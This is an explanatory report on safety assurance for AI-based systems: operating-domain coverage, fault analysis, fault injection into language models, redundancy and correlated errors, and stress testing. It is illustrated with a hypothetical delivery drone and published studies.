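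They then used two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the sample conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the calibrated threshold it accepted only 59% of the samples inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of either. The researchers also tested the vertical data with one region removed. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of points from the missing region, while the new method accepted 4%, or 0.6% once the researchers gave the program examples of what to exclude.

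The method is much less reliable when there are few records and many attributes. In a sparse five-dimensional test at a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true domain was at most 3% with the standard rule for the width of the curves, and up to 59% with a narrower setting.

The paper also states that the result shows where data are dense, not where a system is safe. If the drone had often flown in low winter sun and failed to detect people, those flights would still put low winter sun inside its ODD, whereas an expert would exclude it after reading one incident report. But the expert might never notice that all the high-altitude flights had taken place around noon. The two descriptions seem most useful together. The manufacturer needs more tests in conditions that experts have declared but no flight has covered, and it needs to find out why any flights took place in conditions the experts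 ruled out.

### Completeness and representativeness

EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". A complete test set includes every relevant combination of conditions. In a representative one, the frequency of each condition roughly matches the frequency specified in the ODD. A test set with one flight in every combination would be complete but quite unlike ordinary use. Ten thousand flights over sunny lawns might resemble ordinary use without covering snow.

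*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) measures representativeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sum of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*) over all the conditions, where *P* is the share of each condition that the operational design domain prescribes and *Q* is its share in the tests. The divergence is zero when the shares match and grows as they differ more.

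Suppose 80% of the drone's deliveries go to housing estates and 20% to open grass, but the test flights were 20% estates and 80% grass. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln ¼, or about 0.83. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating a divergence of 0.5 or more as a failure. Changing the test flights to 60% estates and 40% grass would lower it to 0.09, which they would call good. These bands are their own rules of thumb, and EASA has set no threshold.

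Some coverage checks compare the tests with the operational design domain (ODD) one attribute at a time. These checks would pass if half the test flights were high and half low, and half were at noon and half near sunset, as the ODD prescribes, even if no high flight took place near sunset. Finding that gap requires checking combinations of attributes.

In April, the same DLR group addressed combinations of attributes in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). The paper aims to turn EASA's demand for completeness into something engineers can count. Its method divides each attribute into ranges, or bins, removes combinations that cannot happen or cannot matter, and requires at least one test in every remaining combination.

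One example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five variables: the height difference between the aircraft, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these variables into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers assumed that the other aircraft flies level and set aside the previous advice, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

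Limits on climb and descent rates shortened the list further. Suppose a pilot can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With ten seconds left, two aircraft more than about 630 feet apart vertically cannot come within 100 feet of each other, so that case needs no test. Together with a rule that removes aircraft already moving apart, these limits cut the list to 76,416.

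Existing simulations, with 1.97 million rows of data, covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.6%. The low figure is not very surprising, because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but it shows that a large dataset can still leave most combinations untested. The method produced a list of 74,415 untested combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations. It has not yet shown that any system is free of critical gaps.

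The two simplifying assumptions removed 99.7% of the original combinations, and the physical rules then removed 60% of what was left. The claim that the method keeps every safety-relevant combination therefore applies only to encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, and those in which it suddenly climbs would need their own analysis.

Full coverage would show only that every bin had been tested at least once. Stefani and colleagues point out that a test can run the faulty part of a program without the fault causing an error, or without the error causing a failure. They also note that two inputs in neighbouring bins may look very different to a neural network, so evenly covering the operating conditions need not mean evenly covering what the network has learned.

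In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes a related check for training data, which involves listing the scenarios an ODD allows, removing the implausible ones, and looking for remaining scenarios with no recorded examples. The paper is a research plan and has no results yet.

### Pairs and triples for the delivery drone

Testing every combination is often impractical, since each test of the drone requires a flight with a person on the ground. If its manufacturer picks six attributes and gives each five levels, there are 15,625 combinations.

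| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Altitude (metres) | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
| Height of the sun (degrees) | 5, 15, 30, 45, 60 |
| Visibility (kilometres) | 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 |
| Ground | Grass, paving, gravel, bare soil, snow |
| Person's posture | Standing, walking, sitting, crouching, lying |
| Person's clothing | Dark, pale, green, patterned, reflective |

Six attributes with five values each have 5⁶ = 15,625 full combinations. Engineers often cover every pair of values instead, on the theory that most failures depend on only one or two conditions. EASA also anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD in its objectives. The six attributes form 15 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 375 to cover. They also form 20 groups of three, each with 125 combinations, which makes 2,500 triples.

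Altitude and sun height alone have 25 combinations, and one flight can test only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 25 flights. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 125.

Both minimums are achievable here. For pairs, the levels of each attribute are numbered from 0 to 4 in the order shown. Each of the 25 ways to choose two numbers *a* and *b* from that range gives one flight, whose six attributes are *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b* and *a* + 4*b*, keeping only the remainder after division by five. The values of any two attributes determine *a* and *b*, so every pair occurs in exactly one flight.

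This saves a huge number of flights, but it leaves many combinations of conditions untested. The only flight at 100 metres with the sun at 5 degrees has *a* = 4 and *b* = 0, which puts all the other attributes at level 4. The person below is therefore lying on snow in reflective clothing, in the best visibility on the list. If the detector finds that person, the manufacturer can count "high altitude, low sun" as covered without learning whether the detector would find someone in green on a lawn in the same conditions.

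Each flight contains 20 triples of conditions, so 25 flights cover at most 500 of the 2,500. A failure that needs one particular triple has a one-in-five chance of turning up. Increasing the number of flights to 125 covers every triple, but only one in five of the four-way combinations.

Some failures escape no matter how many attributes the tests combine. The detector might fail when the sun is at 10 degrees, between two of the chosen levels. Or it might miss one person in ten under some pair of conditions, so a single flight under that pair would have a 90% chance of going well. Some combinations are also impossible. In northern Europe the sun reaches 60 degrees only around midsummer, when there is no snow on a customer's lawn. The scheme includes one flight with both snow and a 60-degree sun. Cancelling it also loses the 14 other pairs it would have tested, so the manufacturer needs more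 than 25 flights.

### Splitting the domain into micro-ODDs

A manufacturer can also divide an ODD into small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with its own tests and safety claim. The drone's maker might start with flights below 60 metres, over grass, with the sun more than 30 degrees above the horizon, and add other parts as it gathers evidence. If the claim for winter afternoons fails, the claim for the original conditions can still be valid.

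Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, tried this on a simulated locomotive in a virtual copy of a freight yard in Munich. The locomotive only had to drive from one track to another and stop there, in easy conditions with clear skies between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They split the route into four micro-ODDs, each with more complicated track than the last. The obstacles were plain cubes with edges from half a metre to three metres, placed on the locomotive's own track or a neighbouring one. They tested eight arrangements, each with six sizes of cube and once without any, for a total of 56 runs.

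The locomotive's software generally detected the small cubes but missed the large ones. Detection became intermittent at around two metres, and with its default settings the software failed to group the laser reflections from bigger cubes into a single object. A three-metre cube is roughly the size of a freight wagon, probably the obstacle a railway engineer would worry about least. A tester who checked only the half-metre minimum, assuming that anything bigger was easier to see, would have missed the failure, whereas starting with large obstacles would have revealed it at once.

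The runs also exposed more ordinary faults. The software's map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points, so the software placed the track slightly wrong on curves and braked for cubes on the neighbouring line. When there was no obstacle, the locomotive drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

Small domains worked well for finding faults, but the study provides less evidence about recombining them. Schäfer and Cichon tested one task in good weather, and passing every micro-ODD separately would not show that a locomotive can handle moving from one to the next, or two changes at once. Using smaller domains also means having more of them, and giving each its own claim does not reduce the number of combinations to cover.

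The cubes are a clever way to avoid listing obstacles, since any list will omit something, but they suit this software only because it just had to detect that the track was blocked. They can't replace real objects for the drone's detector, which has to tell a person from a garden chair.

### The objection that the list is never complete

Coverage measures how much of a list of operating conditions the tests have reached, but the list may omit conditions that matter. ISO 34503 states that, in practice, no definition of an operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything in the place where a vehicle operates. The problem is worse for a general-purpose language model because people use it for almost anything.

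Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, has argued that rare events may have a heavy tail: there may be so many kinds, each so unusual, that fixing one hardly reduces the overall danger. Suppose the drone meets an unlisted and dangerous condition once in every hundred deliveries. If there are ten such conditions, each occurring once in a thousand deliveries, then ten thousand deliveries will almost certainly reveal them all. If there are ten thousand, each occurring once in a million deliveries, the same amount of testing will reveal about a hundred, and fixing all of those will reduce the danger by only 1%. Early on, the manufacturer would see the same rate of surprises in both cases.

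The usual reply is that a partial list can still be monitored and revised. ISO asks for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle crosses it. PAS 1883 requires that writers can add attributes later and that the vehicle monitors itself and the listed conditions while it drives. An incomplete operational design domain that a vehicle enforces is safer than none, because a rain limit works even if nobody has thought about shadows.

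But a vehicle cannot check for a condition that nobody has listed, except indirectly, by detecting that its behaviour or inputs have become unusual. Revision comes only after someone has noticed a problem, possibly after someone has been hurt. The reply is therefore convincing for conditions that recur often enough to learn from, but weak for a heavy tail of rare ones. For those, the manufacturer has to rely on a system that fails harmlessly when something unforeseen happens.

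Revising the description of operating conditions can also make a complete test set incomplete, even if the drone and the weather stay the same. Suppose the drone's maker realises that it forgot wind and adds it as a seventh attribute with five levels. The full combinations rise from 15,625 to 78,125, and there are 150 new pairs. If all 25 original flights took place in calm air, they cover 30 of the new pairs, leaving 120 untested.

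## Fault analysis and redundancy

A drone that passes all its test flights can still hurt someone if its camera freezes during a delivery, or if two working parts act on outdated information. Engineers look for such problems on paper before any flight, and this can lead them to add limits to the operating envelope that they would not find by flying in different weather.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

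Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from the parts. Engineers list each component, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. Many then score every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to notice in time. They multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first. With invented scores, part of the drone's table might look like this:

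| Part and failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Hard to notice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera repeats one old picture | Detector still reports clear ground after somebody walks in | 10 | 3 | 9 | 270 |
| Water drop on the lens | Detector misses a person | 10 | 5 | 4 | 200 |
| Altimeter reads too high | Drone descends below 20 metres and sees too little ground | 7 | 2 | 5 | 70 |
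| Radio link drops | Operator cannot stop the delivery | 8 | 4 | 1 | 32 |

The frozen camera ranks highest because an old picture of an empty lawn looks normal. If the camera stamped each picture with the time, the software could easily detect a repeated picture. That might cut the last score from 9 to 2 and the product to 60. The manufacturer can then limit the detector's inputs to pictures less than half a second old. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres in that time.

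Multiplying the scores in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) gives only a rough guide to risk, because a severity of 10 is not exactly twice as bad as a severity of 5. Analysts using FMEA also usually consider one failure at a time, so they can miss two failures that are dangerous only in combination.

### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree works backwards from a harmful event. Engineers write down what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and so on. They join causes with AND if all of them must occur, and with OR if any one is enough.

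Suppose the event is that the drone lowers a parcel onto a person. Somebody has to be at the drop point AND the detector has to miss them AND the operator has to overlook the mistake. The detector might miss them because the picture is frozen OR the lens is wet OR the model makes an error.

Suppose somebody is at the drop point in one delivery in 100, an improved version of the detector misses one person in 1,000, and the operator overlooks one miss in ten. If these are independent, all three happen in 1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 of deliveries, or one in a million.

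But the operator is watching the same video as the detector. Suppose all the detector's misses happen in the 1% of deliveries with low sun, where it misses one person in ten, and glare makes the operator overlook nine in ten of those misses. The chance that both miss a person on a given delivery is then 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 9/10, or nine in a million. For low-sun deliveries alone, it is nine in 10,000.

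This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. The fault tree leads to a limit on supervision. The operator counts as a safeguard only if they can see the drop point directly or through a second camera that the sun does not blind at the same time.

For hardware, engineers often estimate what fraction of a part's failures would also disable its duplicate. If each of a drone's two flight computers fails once in 10,000 flights, and 5% of those failures disable both, the drone loses both about once in 200,000 flights. Assuming the failures were independent would give an estimate of once in 100 million flights.

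### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly to deal with accidents in which every component works as intended. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process, the commands each controller sends, and the information it gets back. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it in the wrong circumstances, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for what could cause each of the dangerous cases they found.

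Suppose the drone takes ten seconds to carry out the command "lower the parcel", and the software checks for people only before it starts. From 20 metres up, a camera with a 60-degree field of view sees about 11.5 metres in each direction from the drop point. A jogger moving at 3 metres per second covers 30 metres in ten seconds, so they could start outside the camera's view and end up under the parcel even if the detector and winch both work correctly. An FMEA of the parts would probably miss this hazard, because no part has failed.

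The drone may therefore lower the parcel only while the detector keeps reporting clear ground, and the winch must stop as soon as those reports stop. This limit means the detector must also work with a parcel hanging in the middle of its picture. If none of the training pictures included one, the manufacturer must collect more data.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so the manufacturer can't use it to judge whether the jogger is a bigger danger than the frozen camera. The analysis also depends on the analysts drawing the right diagram. If they leave out the customer, who may walk out to collect the parcel, they will miss whatever the customer does.

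### The objection that learned models do not fail at random

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, thinks AI developers have borrowed some of these methods without noticing the assumptions behind them. As Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, FMEA and fault trees come from hardware safety, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur until someone changes it. A learned model is harder still to analyze, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf concludes that measuring such a system as if it failed at random would not uncover the flaws that cause its failures.

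The drone's fault tree includes a single figure for the detector's miss rate. Like any single accuracy figure, it depends on operating conditions, so it will vary with how often each customer flies in low sun. A motor's failure rate, by contrast, should be similar for two customers who use the motor in similar ways.

Rueß and Burton (2022) argued in *Safe AI* that tracing how component faults spread through a system is not enough when nobody could fully specify what the system should do.

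Khlaaf's own paper accepts FMEA and fault trees as parts of a wider assessment of the whole system, which partly answers the objection. The drone's motors, chips and radio still break at random. A fault tree is also useful without probabilities, because drawing one is enough to show that the operator and the detector depend on the same picture. Khlaaf's objection is therefore a good reason not to give a learned model one failure rate for all conditions, but not a reason to stop tracing what depends on what.

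### How the standards divide the work

Two international documents from 2024 try to combine the old methods with new ones. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions in any industry, and its full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
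- **Class II:** existing standards cover part of the work, and engineers can identify additional methods for the rest.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough.

One product can contain components of different classes. The code libraries that run the drone's neural network could be Class I, while the trained model is Class II or III. The required work also depends on what the technology does. The detector makes automatic decisions within a safety function, which puts it at the most demanding usage level. A model that only plans the order of deliveries and is isolated from the safety functions could follow existing standards whatever its class.

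TR 5469 also suggests applying FMEA to the training process, which partly answers Khlaaf. For example, the picture-labelling step can fail if labellers skip people who are lying down. The analysis treats the resulting gap in the data as a mistake with a cause that somebody can fix, and it does not require a failure rate.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts these ideas to production road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but not well enough. If the drone were a car, its frozen camera would fall under ISO 26262 and its trouble with low sun under ISO 21448. The older standards still cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle, although ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex with an STPA example.

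Different safety standards can apply to parts of the same AI system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system as a whole, while the older ISO 26262 still covers ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs. According to *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025), ISO 26262 sets numerical failure-rate limits for hardware, but for software it prescribes development and testing methods instead.

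These rules are still changing. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. ISO and IEC are also preparing a more formal specification on the subject of TR 5469. The comment period for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a draft set of examples, closed in April.

### Fault injection

Engineers can check parts of a fault analysis by causing faults on purpose. They might flip a bit in a computer's memory, change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or corrupt a sensor reading, and compare the output with that of a normal run.

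Much of this research concerns soft errors, which are temporary bit flips caused by, for example, a high-energy particle hitting a chip. TR 5469 states that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to them. Recent experiments suggest that language models have low vulnerability to most flips but high vulnerability to a few.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the instructions of a graphics processor while it ran six small language models, with 4,000 runs per model. They counted a run as abnormal if it crashed or if any part of the output changed. On average, 21.7% of runs were abnormal with one fault and 85.6% with eight. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, eight faults would do so in 85.9% of runs (1 − 0.783⁸), so the faults seem to have acted roughly independently.

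The effect of a flipped bit depended heavily on its position. When the researchers flipped one of the lower bits of a 32-bit value, fewer than 1% of runs finished with a wrong output and no warning. When they flipped the top bit of the exponent, the figure reached 24.2% in the Llama 3.2 models. Flipping that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2¹²⁸, and in one run it turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

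Silent errors like this are worse for the drone than a detector crash. If the detector crashes, the drone can respond to the missing report by keeping its parcel, but a wrong report that the ground is clear gives it no warning.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) measured how often faults led to wrong answers. They tested three language models with up to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 kinds of task, flipping one bit per run in either a stored weight or an intermediate result. The largest average drops in accuracy were 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on tasks such as writing code. These drops are much smaller than Chai and colleagues' rate of abnormal runs, partly because a model can change a word and still give the right answer.

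The effect of a fault also depended on when it occurred. On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell from 83.71% to 79.47% when the fault hit a calculation for the first token (word or piece of a word) of the answer. Faults during later tokens made no difference, because the model had already answered. Huang and colleagues suggest producing the first token twice and comparing the results, which adds little computation and protects the step most vulnerable to faults.

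These experiments measure how much damage a fault does once it happens. To fill in a fault tree, an engineer also needs to know how often such faults occur on the actual hardware. That rate may be quite different for a satellite, which is exposed to more radiation, than for a delivery drone. Single bit flips are also the mildest case. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how multiple flips in a model's parameters can lead to incoherent text, drifting meaning or a sudden failure to generate anything.

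The effect of a sensor fault can depend on the operating conditions. Skoglund and colleagues tested a neural network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery from its voltage, current and temperature. They fixed one bit of an input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle, repeating this for nearly every bit. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimate. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, yet these temperature faults affected the estimates least, so the researchers couldn't have ranked the dangers by looking at the inputs alone.

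One fault, which fixed a bit of the voltage input at 1, had no effect until the battery fell below about 44% charge. The software scales each input to between 0 and 1, and that bit is already 1 for values from 0.5 up to 1. The fault leaves a reading of 0.6 unchanged but turns 0.4 into 1.6. A test on a nearly full battery would have missed it. A range check would catch the 1.6, since no valid reading exceeds 1, but fixing the same bit at 0 turns 0.6 into 0.15, which passes the check. Manufacturers of systems like this should therefore inject faults throughout the declared conditions.

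Hardware faults can also occur while a model is being trained. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected such faults while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused brief spikes in the training error, and others left lasting differences in the parameters. Repeating the latest training step whenever a detector flagged a harmful update largely prevented the damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the faults with the largest immediate effect are not always the most harmful, because some effects fade while others bias later updates. These results may be incomplete, since *LLM-PRISM* (2026) argues that tests that use simple bit flips and short training runs can miss problems that permanent chip faults cause over a long run.

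Hardware faults during training complicate the distinction between random and systematic failures. A particle might hit a training computer at random, but if the damage survives into the finished model, the manufacturer copies it into every drone. All the drones will then make the same mistake on the same pictures, so carrying two copies of the model won't help.

### Whether redundancy multiplies safety

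The usual argument for redundancy is that two mediocre detectors can together make an excellent safeguard. The drone keeps its parcel if either detector sees somebody. If each misses one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both should miss the same person only once in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases.

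Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, compared with only about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Several programmers, working separately, had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers.

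Programs can fail together even if their programmers make different mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of a drone's pictures of people are hard, perhaps because of low sun, and that two models that detect people each miss the person in 10% of the hard pictures and never miss anyone in the rest. Each model therefore fails on 1% × 10% of all the pictures, or one in 1,000. If their misses are independent within the hard pictures, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate of one in 1,000,000 that we would expect if their misses were independent across all the pictures.

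Eckhardt and Lee gave the general rule in 1985. Let *θ* be the chance that a model fails on a particular input, and let *p* be the average of *θ* over all inputs. If two models find the same inputs hard but otherwise fail independently, then:

chance that both fail = *p*² + variance of *θ*

Here *p*² is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000099, which adds up to 0.0001. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. The two models could also fail together more often than the formula predicts. If they miss exactly the same people in the hard pictures, they fail together once in 1,000, and the second model adds nothing.

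In the main example, the second model still reduces misses tenfold, so it is worth having. But the manufacturer could get the same improvement with one model by narrowing the operating envelope to exclude the conditions that produce nine-tenths of the hard pictures. To apply this limit, the drone can calculate the sun's height from the time and its position. The manufacturer would lose less than 1% of its deliveries, which may cost less than adding a second model.

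Language models also share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities grew.

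The 60% figure is a particular problem for voting, because two models that share a wrong answer can outvote a third that is right. For two detectors that can only report a person or clear ground, what matters is how often both are wrong, which the figure does not measure. It also comes from text, and the figure for images of people could be higher or lower. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that models bought from two companies are independent.

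TR 5469 recommends making redundant models differ in as many ways as possible, including their development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. For the drone, a different sensor seems the most promising. Low sun doesn't affect a thermal camera, though the camera may miss a person on a hot afternoon when the ground is as warm as they are. If no condition is hard for both cameras, at least one should detect the person. The manufacturer could then allow deliveries in low sun, but only while the thermal camera works. If it breaks, the operating envelope has to shrink to the conditions the ordinary camera can handle alone.

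TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can find shared failures, but it might miss the most important one if it renders glare unrealistically. The manufacturer should therefore also run both detectors on the same real pictures and count how often they miss the same person. In 1,000 pictures of people in low sun, each model in the example would miss about 100, and both would miss about 10 if their misses were independent. If they shared 60 misses instead, the second model would detect only 40 of the 100 people the first missed. Separate tests would not reveal this overlap, because each model would show a 10% miss rate in either case.

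## Stress tests and mathematical proofs of where a model fails

Counting misses in low sun shows how a detector performs in one condition. The manufacturer also needs to know how far conditions can worsen before the detector becomes unsafe. It can search for that point by starting from either safe or unsafe conditions.

Suppose the detector finds a person in a clear photograph, and an engineer adds artificial fog in steps from 1 to 10. If the detector loses the person at step 7, the safe range for that photograph ends before step 7. If a mathematical proof shows that no fog up to step 2 can hide the person, the safe range extends at least to step 2. The true boundary lies between these two limits. A better search might find a failure at step 5, and a better proof might reach step 3. A search that finds no failure at step 4 may have missed one, and the detector may still work at step 3 even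 if the proof stops at step 2.

### Raising one condition at a time

The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes how to define a system's operating conditions, test it near or beyond their limits, and measure how its performance falls. An engineer first picks a condition, such as fog, rotation or sensor noise, and decides what performance is still acceptable. They then increase it in steps until performance drops below that level, repeat the test for combinations of conditions, and set the operating limit some distance short of the point of failure.

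Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, ran such a test on software that spots drones from the ground. They added synthetic fog at ten strengths to the same test videos, so that only the fog changed. They compared two versions of a common detector, one trained on clear pictures and the other on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones. The score in the table, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the targets, draws tighter boxes around them and raises fewer false alarms.

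| Fog strength | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on clear and foggy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.08 | 0.122 | 0.437 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.365 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Suppose a customer requires a score of at least 0.45. The first version fails in the lightest fog, so its boundary lies between no fog and 0.05. The second passes at 0.07 and fails at 0.08. With one step of margin, its limit would be 0.06.

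Testing only clear air and the thickest fog would have been misleading, because a straight line between those two scores gives about 0.29 at a fog strength of 0.07, where the first version scored only 0.188. Most of the loss came from missed targets, which are the dangerous kind of error for a delivery drone looking for people. The first version found 92% of the drones in clear air and 38% at 0.07, while the boxes it still drew fitted about as well as in clear air.

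A manufacturer could not copy these limits into a product manual, because the fog strengths do not convert into metres of visibility. The program put the thickest fog in the middle of each picture instead of using real distances. When the researchers spread the fog evenly, the first version's score rose from 0.373 to 0.492 at the lowest strength and from 0.022 to 0.114 at the highest. A limit from simulated fog therefore needs checking in real fog, in units the operator can measure.

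For the delivery drone, that unit is kilometres of visibility. Suppose the manufacturer accepts a miss rate of at most 1% and tests the detector at visibilities lowered in steps of 200 metres, with enough pictures at each step to estimate the rate. From an altitude of 40 metres, the detector passes down to 1.4 kilometres. From 100 metres, it passes at 2.8 kilometres but fails at 2.6, so the declared limit of 2 kilometres is too low at that height. If the drone's visibility sensor can read up to 10% too high, the true visibility could be only 2.5 kilometres when the sensor reads 2.8. Requiring a reading of at least 3.1 kilometres for flights at 100 metres would keep the true visibility above 2.8.

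### Advai's case study

Some companies sell this kind of testing. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques, describes how the company turns failure points into operating limits. Advai looks for natural weaknesses that a person could guess, such as trouble with a skewed, foggy or rotated image. It also looks for adversarial weaknesses, where small, unexpected changes to the input make the system fail. It then defines the points beyond which the system is likely to fail, and suggests that the customer make one manager responsible for setting suitable limits.

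The case study lists four limitations. The testing cannot cover every scenario. It requires experts, who have to repeat it as technology and threats change. The customer needs its own specialists to judge which failures it can tolerate in a given use. Finally, very strict limits may prevent a system from learning and adapting. Advai reports no performance figures, so a reader can't tell how close its limits come to the real failure points, or whether customers had fewer failures after adopting them.

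The two kinds of weakness also require different limits. An operator can obey a rule against flying in fog, but nobody can see whether a few hundred pixels have each changed by one step of brightness. The limits for adversarial failures are therefore mainly on who can access the camera, the pictures and the model.

### Searching for failures

Random noise is a poor way to find adversarial failures. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, all with equal influence on the detector's score for "person". If noise moves each pixel up or down one step at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total effect is typically that of about 100 pixels (the square root of 10,000). An attacker with access to the model can calculate which way to move each pixel to lower the score. Moving all 10,000 pixels this way has a hundred times the effect. The standard method, projected gradient descent, makes many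 small moves of this kind and pulls the picture back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit.

Even this search can miss failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between programs that check neural networks. One set of 60 problems includes failures designed to be hard for standard searches to find. A deliberately simple entrant that searched with projected gradient descent found none of these failures, while the overall winner found 45.

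A search can also find failures that are of little use to engineers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into an automated car's lane too late for any automated car to avoid it. The paper's method looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. A simulator includes disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and other people's movements, each with a probability. A learning program picks the disturbances step by step, and earns a higher score if the run ends in failure and if the disturbances were likely. The method needs no access to the inner workings of the system under test.

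Suppose the drone's parcel hits someone if a violent gust arrives at the wrong moment, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. It also hits someone if three ordinary, independent events coincide: a light gust (1 in 10), a step forward by the customer (1 in 20) and a late picture (1 in 50). The chance of all three is 1 in 10,000, so the search should rank this combination above the violent gust. An engineer who tested only extreme weather would miss it. But the ranking depends on the simulator's probabilities, and may put the wrong failure first if customers step forward more often than they do in the simulator.

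Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and passed the results to its developers. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure in that work as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. A variant of the method searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system it was due to replace did not. That comparison is useful after any software update, because an update can reduce total failures and still introduce new ones.

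In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a program to steer two simulated ships so that a third ship, with an automatic collision-avoidance system, would hit one of them. Averaged over five training runs, the program caused collisions in 66.8% of 100 traffic cases. Because the program was trained to cause collisions, this figure does not estimate how often ships would collide in ordinary traffic. The researchers also knew beforehand that the collision-avoidance system could not consider several ships at once.

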